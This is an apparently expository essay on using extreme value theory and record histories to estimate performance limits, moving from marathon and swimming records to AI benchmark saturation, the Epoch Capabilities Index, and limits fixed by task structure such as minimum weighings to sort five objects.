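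| 2023 | 2:00:35 | Kelvin Kiptum | 3 min 31 s faster |
| 2026 | 1:59:30 | Sabastian Sawe | 4 min 36 s faster |

The record has fallen by 5 minutes 25 seconds, more than six times the improvement that the estimate allowed.

Part of the miss may be sampling error. Gruisen repeated the analysis with 2,223 men and data up to May 2017, and estimated a limit of 1:59:55 with a 95% interval from 1:57:00 to 2:02:09. If the earlier estimate had a similar margin of almost three minutes on the fast side, sampling error could explain every record up to 2018, but not the three since then.

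The runners also changed. World Marathon Majors links the improvement in marathon times to top track runners such as Tergat and Gebrselassie taking up the event. This shifts the distribution of times without any new technology, just as a benchmark's scores can jump when the strongest developers start working on it.

In 2017 Nike released the Vaporfly, a running shoe with a light, springy foam sole and a curved carbon-fibre plate. Arderiu and de Fondeville (2021) review the evidence for its effect in *Influence of advanced footwear technology*. In laboratory tests, runners used about 4% less energy, which should make them 2% to 3% faster, but the tests were short and the runners were below elite level. In a comparison of elite marathon times, runners were 1% to 3% faster with the shoes than without them. In another study, the best times of each season fell by 0.5% to 2% between 2016 and 2019.

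The record time fell by 2.8% between Kimetto's run in 2014 and Sawe's in 2026. The shoes could account for anywhere from less than a fifth of that drop, at the bottom of these ranges, to all of it, at the top. They can't explain the records up to 2014, which had already beaten the limit by more than a minute.

Research on women's times also suggests several causes. In *Is Ruth Chepngetich's Marathon World Record Valid?*, Mabe and Smith (2025) found that women's times at the Chicago Marathon began improving faster at some point in the 2010s. A change after 2010 fits their data slightly better than a change after 2016, the last year before the new shoes. They also mention larger financial rewards for records, better training and equipment, and the move away from women-only races, which lets women run behind fast men.

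### When the limit comes back down

A limit can also fall if the rules ban a method. In 2008 swimmers began racing in new full-body suits, which cut drag by up to 35% in independent tests. Suits made entirely of polyurethane followed in 2009. Swimming's governing body banned the suits from the start of 2010.

*Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2019) analysed up to 500 of the best times in each of 34 events between 2001 and 2018. Top times became more frequent over the whole period, with an extra jump in the two suit years. The paper's model corrects the times from those two years for the effect of the suits, so that swimmers from different periods can be compared fairly.

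A record is only ever replaced by a better result, so the times from 2009 stayed on the books after the suits were banned. Records could then stall even while swimmers in ordinary suits kept improving, and someone who saw only the records might mistake the stall for a human limit. The same would happen on a benchmark whose organisers banned web search but kept the old scores on the leaderboard.

Drug testing has a similar effect in weightlifting. Leonelli notes that new tests on stored samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics exposed 61 doping violations, 34 of them by medallists. The sport also abolished its old weight categories and all their records in 2018. Leonelli's main analysis starts in 2017 because a smooth time trend cannot account for either change.

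### Adding a time trend

The obvious remedy is to let the fitted distribution move over time. Arderiu and de Fondeville did this for six road-running events, using the best 100 times of each year from 2001 to 2019. In their model the centre of the distribution is

*a* + *b* × year + *c* × (1 from 2018 onwards, 0 before)

so *b* measures steady improvement and *c* the effect of the shoes. The spread also changes steadily with the year, while all six events share one tail shape. The result is a separate limit for each year.

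| | Men's marathon | Women's marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Record in 2019 | 2:01:39 | 2:14:04 |
| Estimated limit for 2019 | 1:59:43 | 2:13:03 |
| Estimated limit for 2025 | 1:58:13 | 2:12:55 |
| Expected wait for a new record | 2.2 years | 15.4 years |

The men's forecast was good. The model gave about a 10% chance of an official time under two hours before 2025 and about 50% before 2028, and Sawe ran one in 2026.

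The women's forecast failed. In October 2024 Ruth Chepngetich ran 2:09:56 in Chicago, three minutes faster than the estimated limit for 2025. That run has drawn suspicions of doping, but the previous record of about 2:11:53 had already beaten the limit. The best women's times had improved slowly over the two decades before 2019, so the model lowered the women's limit by little more than a second a year.

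Mabe and Smith show how much the estimated limit depends on the trend. They used the times of the ten fastest women in Chicago each year from 1998 to 2023 to estimate the limit for 2024 in three ways.

| Assumed trend | Estimated limit for 2024 | Estimated chance of a winning time under 2:10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2:13:09 | not given |
| Steady improvement | 2:12:33 | 1.1% |
| Change of pace after 2016 | 2:07:15 | 25% |

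All three estimates use the same times. A statistical test strongly favours the third trend over the second, so past data can show that a change has already happened. But moving the date of the change from 2016 to 2010 cuts the estimated probability that the limit was below 2:10 from 98% to 47%. The range of plausible limits under the third trend also extends almost to the men's record, a limit few people in running would believe. Mabe and Smith chose their models after Chepngetich's run, when they knew that a large improvement was possible.

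Mabe and Smith now put less weight on one runner in *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?* (2026). They conclude that another woman would very probably have run under 2:10 within a few years even without Chepngetich.

A curve fitted to the records can also include a trend. In Monash Lens' *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*, the economist Simon Angus describes a model in which innovation continues at a steady rate but gains become harder to achieve. In 2019 the model put the ultimate marathon limit, meant to hold for perhaps hundreds of years, at 1:58:05. The estimate fell to 1:55:40 after the records of 2022 and 2023, and to 1:54:00 after Sawe's run, a drop of about four minutes in seven years.

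His near-term forecasts were more accurate. Kiptum's record moved the predicted date of the first official marathon under two hours from May 2032 to March 2027, which was only 11 months too late.

A trend in AI benchmark scores would account for steady gains from larger training runs and better data, but it would miss a new source of progress that has not yet affected the scores. In Ge and colleagues' model of multiplied S-curves, the reasoning term represents such a source before September 2024.

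### A steadily improving population

Ballerini and Resnick's model of records makes a similar assumption but needs only the record dates and a count of the attempts. The *n*th score is *Z*ₙ + *cn*, where the *Z*ₙ are independent draws from a fixed distribution and *c* is the improvement from one attempt to the next.

The calculation is simplest if the draws follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. If *s* is its scale, the chance that the newest score is a record settles at

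1/(1 + e^(−*c*/*s*) + e^(−2*c*/*s*) + …) = 1 − e^(−*c*/*s*)

If one model in ten sets a record, *c*/*s* is 0.105. With a scale of 5 points, the typical score is rising by about half a point per model. A steady flow of records like this is evidence of progress, but not for or against a ceiling, because distributions with an endpoint can produce it as well as those without one, such as the Gumbel. For example, if scores are spread evenly over a 20-point range that moves up by 0.2 points with each model, about one model in eight sets a record, and the endpoint rises by 4 points every 20 models. The formula can suggest when the endpoint will pass 80% or 90%, but it gives no level at which progress would stop, and it must eventually fail on a percentage scale, where scores cannot exceed 100%.

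The assumption that *c* is constant is also doubtful for AI. Berdahl and colleagues found that records in technology improve much faster than records in sport and, unlike those in other fields, tend to accelerate. A rate measured over the past few years could therefore be too low for the next few.

*Determining the best track performances of all time* (Stephenson and Tawn, 2013) uses a more flexible model, which combines an exponential trend with a population of athletes whose ability changes over time. The paper uses this model to compare runners from different eras, and ranks Lee Evans's 400 metres from 1968 as the best men's performance. Comparing past eras is easier than forecasting, because the data include results from before and after each change.

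### Counting results above the boundary

An analyst can also accept that the limit will move and try to notice quickly when it does. Zhang and colleagues' capability boundary suits this because 2% of new models should score above it. If six or more out of 100 new models do, it is reasonable to suspect a change, because that would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

Suppose a tenth of new models use a method that puts 60% of those models above the boundary. In a batch of 100 new models, the expected number above the boundary rises from two to about eight, and the batch will trigger the warning about four times in five. Zhang and colleagues used a check of this kind to find the shift on MATH Level 5.

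In sport, a surge in top results can be a sign of a new method, but not a reliable one. Arderiu and de Fondeville counted how many of the 200 best men's marathon times were run in each year. The count rose in 2018 and 2019, as new shoes spread among elite runners. It had also jumped in 2012 for no clear reason, though other researchers suggested that cooler weather had helped.

Counts can also rise because the data became more complete. Spearing and colleagues found that the swimming database covers only important competitions in some early years and all high-level ones later. The same can happen when a leaderboard becomes popular, so the share of models above the boundary is a safer measure than the number, though the share can also mislead if weaker developers join or leave.

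This remedy needs the fewest assumptions about the future, but it gives no warning because the new method must produce results before anyone can count them.

### A rate of breakthroughs

To forecast a change, an analyst has to assume how often such changes occur. If breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). With one breakthrough every five years on average, that chance is 18% for one year and 45% for three.

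The rate of breakthroughs has to be estimated from past technologies, and few datasets contain more than one or two clear cases. The running data cover 19 years and include the shoes, while the swimming data cover 18 years and include the suits. Two breakthroughs in 37 years give a rate of one every 18 or 19 years, but the 95% range is one every 5 years to one every 150 years. The true rate in sport may well be lower, because researchers are more likely to study events in which the equipment changed, but the rate in AI is probably higher.

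Even a poor estimate of the rate improves the forecast in the two-method example. After three years of method A, the analyst had good reason to rule out an endpoint above 75% for that method. Suppose a new method's endpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70% and 100%. The chance that next year's endpoint exceeds 75% is then the chance of a breakthrough times 25/30.

| Average time between breakthroughs | Chance that next year's endpoint is above 75% |
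|---|---|
| 5 years | 15% |
| 18.5 years | 4.4% |
| 150 years | 0.6% |

More scores from method A would not reduce any of these chances. The true endpoint of 95% looked nearly impossible when the analyst treated the interval for method A as a forecast, but it no longer does.

The assumed size of the improvement matters as much as the rate, and the evidence for it is even weaker. The shoes improved times by perhaps 1% to 3%, while small models' scores on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94%. No obvious rule determines which past technologies are similar enough to AI to count. Lindy's law, which Alexander used, avoids that choice but depends on the trend's starting date.

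### What endpoint estimates are good for

Endpoint estimates are still useful for judging the limit of present methods. A developer deciding whether to train another hundred models with the same recipe faces much the same question that Einmahl and He asked about sprinters. In the two-method example, the interval after three years correctly showed that method A could add at most one more point, which was a good reason to look for method B.

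The estimates can also last when conditions change little, as all three of the estimated limits for the men's 100 metres have so far.

When a result beats a well-supported limit, that is evidence that something has changed. In 2019 Kipchoge ran a marathon in 1:59:40 at an event in Vienna, with rotating pacemakers who shielded him from the wind. Arderiu and de Fondeville estimated that the limit for official races that year was 1:59:43. They concluded that he would have been very unlikely to run 1:59:40 under normal race conditions, and the result never counted as a record.

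Statisticians have used the same reasoning to examine suspicious performances. In 1993 the Chinese runner Wang Junxia set a world record for the 3,000 metres. Smith later calculated that if someone broke the old record, the chance of a time at least as good as Wang's was 0.00047. This strengthened suspicions of doping. The comparable figure for Chepngetich's marathon was 0.35, even assuming only a steady trend, so Mabe and Smith saw no reason in the times alone to doubt her record.

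The probability that a breach reflects a new method depends on the size of the breach and on how often new methods arrive. Suppose the chance of a breach is 5% if nothing has changed and 90% if a new method has arrived. If new methods arrive in one year out of twenty, a breach raises the probability of a new method from 5% to only about 49%. Gebrselassie's breach of seven seconds in 2008 was weak evidence of this kind. A breach of 20 points on a benchmark would be much stronger evidence, once the analyst had confirmed that the answers hadn't leaked and the test conditions were the same.

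## From a limit on a test to a limit on ability

New methods can raise scores above an estimated limit, but never above 100%. Once a model scores 100%, AI may still improve without raising the record, because the score can't measure ability beyond what the questions require.

### Equal steps in ability, shrinking steps in score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to measure progress on a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. It uses the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues developed, with a capability *C* for each AI model and a difficulty *D* and slope *α* for each test:

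score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

An AI model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope of the curve of score against capability depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a slightly better model solves most of them, so the curve is steep.

Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year, and two tests both have a slope of 1/7. The older test has a difficulty of 150 and the newer one 178.

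| Year | Capability | Score on the older test | Score on the newer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 164 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 178 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 192 | 99.8% | 88% |

Each year adds 14 × 1/7 = 2 to the exponent. On the older test, the yearly gain falls from 38 points to 10 and then to less than 2. With 1,000 questions, the best model would make two or three mistakes in year 3 and probably none in year 4 or later. The largest gains on the newer test come in the same three years.

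Real tests differ widely in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two of equal difficulty (145.4). Scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, go from 20% to 80% as capability rises by about 13 points. The same increase on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, takes about 35 points. If capability rises by 14 points a year, that increase takes eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. How soon a record history flattens therefore depends on the test's mix of tasks as well as on the speed of AI progress.

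### Joining old tests to new ones

The index connects tests through the AI models that took more than one of them. In the example above, the model from year 1 scores 88% on the older test and 12% on the newer one. Those scores are 2 and −2 in logits, a difference of 4. Dividing by the slope of 1/7 shows that the newer test is 28 points harder. This puts an AI model that took only the newer test on the same scale as one that took only the older test.

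A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

Epoch AI first rescales scores on tests where guessing earns marks or where it knows the error rate. If guessing earns *g* and the highest possible score is *c*, the rescaled score is

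(score − *g*) / (*c* − *g*)

On a test with four options per question, 25% becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%. On the original version of FrontierMath's main set, which had an error rate of 43%, a score of 57% becomes 100%. Without this correction, a perfect system's 57% would count as barely above halfway, and with a slope of 1/7 the formula would put its capability only about two points above the test's difficulty. The correction can't account for errors that nobody has found.

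The links are weakest at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores on them are still on the flat lower part of the curve. If an AI model answers every question on a test correctly, we learn only that its capability is far above the test's difficulty. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on every test would get no index value until someone wrote harder tests.

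### A scale with no maximum

Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record by GPT-6 Astra.

The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 points in June 2026. Five months at 14 points a year would have brought the frontier to about 168, so the new record is roughly six points above that. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about three points either way, so the gap is larger than the usual noise, but it comes from only one model.

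Epoch AI states that the index has no maximum. A perfect score on any single test corresponds to infinite capability, and harder tests can always extend the scale. An analyst fitting a levelling-off curve to the index therefore has no natural upper limit to guide the fit, as with METR's time horizon.

AI progress could stall even on a scale without a maximum. The frontier could stay at 180 for a decade, for example. The limit would then come from that decade's methods, and the scale would still have room for a better method to score higher.

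### The missing unit

A steady gain of 14 points a year on the index is steady progress only if every point represents the same amount of ability, so the index must do more than rank models. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nothing in the data supports this. The distances between models come from choosing the logistic curve. Under that curve, on a test with a slope of 1, models that score 27% and 50% are one unit apart, and those that score 27% and 88% are three units apart. A different S-shaped curve would give different distances and might fit just as well. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was almost the same, with *R*² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

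The problem involves more than the choice between two curves. We can define two new scales for the capabilities in the example above: *G*, which doubles with every 14 points, and *H*, which equals 1 − 1/*G*.

| Year | Capability *C* | *G* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 164 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 178 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 192 | 8 | 0.875 |

We can rewrite the formula for scores in terms of *G* or *H* without changing any of its predictions. Progress is steady on the original scale, exponential on *G* and levels off towards a ceiling of 1 on *H*. Benchmark scores can't show which scale is the true measure of ability, so a curve that bends towards a ceiling on one of them is weak evidence of a limit on ability.

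A complete halt, however, would not depend on the choice of scale. If no new model ever beat the one from year 2, progress would stop on all three scales, at 178, 4 and 0.75, because the models are in the same order on each. Lewis accepts that scores are a reasonable guide to order.

Educational testers have had the same problem when linking tests for different school years. Lewis notes that, depending on the method, pupils' progress can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older, and there is little other evidence to show which is right.

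Lewis also objects that people build benchmarks around the models they want to compare. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and so did a wave of new tests in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The faster rise of the index since 2024 could therefore come partly from tests that suit reasoning models. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, since newer tests may really have steeper slopes and the index may account for them correctly.

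A single number can also hide differences between skills. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied 12 benchmarks on one leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.79 between them. The standard statistical tests detected only one general factor. But when Zhu left out each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others, three factors usually did slightly better than one, though the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. This result leaves open the possibility that models stall at one skill while gains in others keep the index rising.

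The best reply is that a scale can be useful without a natural unit. In a comment on Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a reader points out that temperature had a similar problem. Thermometers based on different physical effects agree at the two points used to calibrate them, but not in between. Engineers get around such problems by checking whether a measurement predicts an outcome they care about.

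The index does fairly well on that standard. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had tested to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. On the rest, the *R*² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Repeating this check today would be partly circular, because METR's time horizons are now among the index's 59 benchmarks. Lewis also concedes that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranking. A different curve would therefore change the details more than the broad picture.

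The reply justifies using the index to compare models and make short-term forecasts, but not to conclude from the shape of the curve that AI ability is approaching a limit or moving away from one.

### Which record histories survive

Designers try to make new benchmarks hard for current models. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, rejected questions that models could answer. Developers stop reporting results on a benchmark once its scores bunch together near the top. A typical history of record scores therefore starts low, rises and flattens.

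With a slope of 1/7, raising a score from 10% to 90% takes about 31 points of capability, or just over two years at the recent pace. If scores on every test started at 10% and the test left use at 90%, a hundred score histories would all show a slowdown even though capability rose in a straight line throughout.

Selection also affects which tests have histories long enough to study. A test that goes from 10% to 90% in two releases leaves only two or three records, too few for the regression by Erdil and Sevilla, which required at least four. Long histories therefore tend to come from tests on which progress was slow. But tests on which models make no progress may also be missing, because developers have little reason to report them. The first effect makes progress look slower than it was, the second makes it look faster, and nobody knows which is larger.

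Akhtar and colleagues chose 60 benchmarks to study. They first searched 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. From these, they considered only those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules, text-only tasks and a well-maintained leaderboard. They then added benchmarks to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Their finding that nearly half were highly saturated therefore applies to popular tests that developers kept using, rather than to all tests.

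Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of a similar age. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated on average, but that trend was not statistically significant.

Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index depends on the number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 70%. The index is then 0.76 on a test with 100 questions, which counts as high saturation, and 0.07 on one with 10,000, which counts as low. A larger test measures the same ten-point gap more precisely, which makes it better at ranking models, but this precision doesn't show how much room they have left to improve.

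As models improve, fewer of the existing questions help to separate them. In the logistic model, the information from a question is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0196 when *p* is 98%, so a question with a 98% chance of a correct answer provides about one thirteenth as much information as one with a 50% chance.

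Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that replacing such questions will become increasingly expensive because only a few experts can write problems that the best models fail. They assume in their economic model that this cost accelerates, and their evidence that experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company with a commercial interest in expert labour. They also argue that test producers will invest too little because most of the benefit goes to others. If they are right, record scores could stop rising because nobody is paying for harder tests, and on a graph the plateau would look much like a limit on AI's ability.

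### Telling perfect scorers apart

Models that all answer a question correctly may still solve it in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether full transcripts of their work, including any reasoning and tool use, show which model is more capable.

The study sorted models by the half-year of their release and simulated saturation with older benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. The prediction methods received only correct solutions to the saturated questions. They then predicted each new model's capability on the remaining, harder questions, using models from the previous half-year for comparison.

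The most successful method used an AI model to compare two transcripts at a time and judge which showed greater capability. Across 16 new models, the method's mean squared error was 0.26, 5.3 times smaller than the baseline's. Methods based on the length and style of the transcripts, or on scoring each transcript separately, did not do significantly better than the baseline.

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage because the baseline assumed no progress. It gave every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat. Still, the result is good evidence that models with identical perfect scores can differ in ability, and that some of the difference is visible in their transcripts.

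The method was also unreliable when the way AI was built changed. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods studied. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, whose solutions looked unlike anything in the comparison group. A new way of building AI can therefore mislead a judge of transcripts, and it can also invalidate an endpoint estimated from scores.

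### Limits set by the task itself

Some tasks have limits that no future method can pass. The evidence for these limits comes from the structure of the task and does not depend on the number of record scores.

A simple case is sorting five objects of different weights with a balance that compares two at a time, using as few weighings as possible in the worst case. Comparing every pair takes 10 weighings. Inserting the objects one by one into a sorted row, starting each time from the middle, takes at most 8.

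Five objects can be in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each weighing has two possible results, so six weighings can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 sets of results. At least two orders must then give the same results, and no method can tell them apart, so the limit can't be lower than seven weighings. Seven weighings allow 128 sets of results, which is more than the number of orders.

A method with seven weighings does exist:

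1. Weigh *A* against *B* and *C* against *D*, then weigh the two heavier objects against each other. Suppose *B* and *D* are the heavier ones and *D* is heavier than *B*. The order so far is *A*, *B*, *D*, with *C* somewhere below *D*.
2. Place *E* in the row *A*, *B*, *D* with two weighings, starting with *B*.
3. Place *C* among the objects lighter than *D*. There are at most three of them, so two weighings are enough.

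The total is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so seven is the exact limit, and no amount of intelligence can lower it. The history of records could not have established this. A record stuck at 8 for twenty years would look the same as one stuck at 7, even though only the record of 8 could be improved.

The proof needs both the counting argument, which shows that six weighings are too few, and the method, which shows that seven are enough. Without a matching method, a bound only rules out lower numbers, and the true limit may be higher. For twelve objects, counting alone gives a minimum of 29 weighings, but the true limit is 30.

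Games with fixed rules can have limits too. In a finite two-player game with no chance and no hidden information, either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw, so no player can do better than draw against a perfect opponent.

Chess ratings also have such a limit, even though the Elo scale has no maximum. If a perfect player beat today's best program in 2% of games and drew the rest, it would average 0.51 points per game, which corresponds to a rating only 7 points higher than the program's. Lewis describes how leading programs draw so often that organisers start their games from unbalanced positions to find out which is better. This in effect replaces a saturated test with a harder one.

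Chance can also limit scores, and unlike an error ceiling, this limit remains even if every official answer is correct. Suppose a test asks which patients will recover. Half of them have a 90% chance of recovery, the other half have a 60% chance, and nothing in their records allows a better forecast. Predicting recovery every time is the best strategy, and it will be right in (90% + 60%)/2 = 75% of cases on average. On a test with 400 patients, luck could move the score by a few percentage points either way.

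All these limits depend on fixed conditions. The information from a new blood test could raise the limit for the medical forecasts. The limit of seven weighings applies only to methods that compare objects in pairs. If the balance gave each object's weight in grams, five weighings would be enough to sort them. An analyst can therefore rely on a structural limit only after checking that the rules, the available information and the scoring will stay the same.

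Broad abilities such as writing software, proving theorems or doing scientific research have no comparable limit on how hard the tasks can be. A particular program may have a proven maximum speed and a particular theorem a shortest proof, but there is always a longer program to write or a harder theorem to prove. Energy, computing hardware and time also limit what any system can do, but calculating those limits requires physics and engineering rather than a list of benchmark records.
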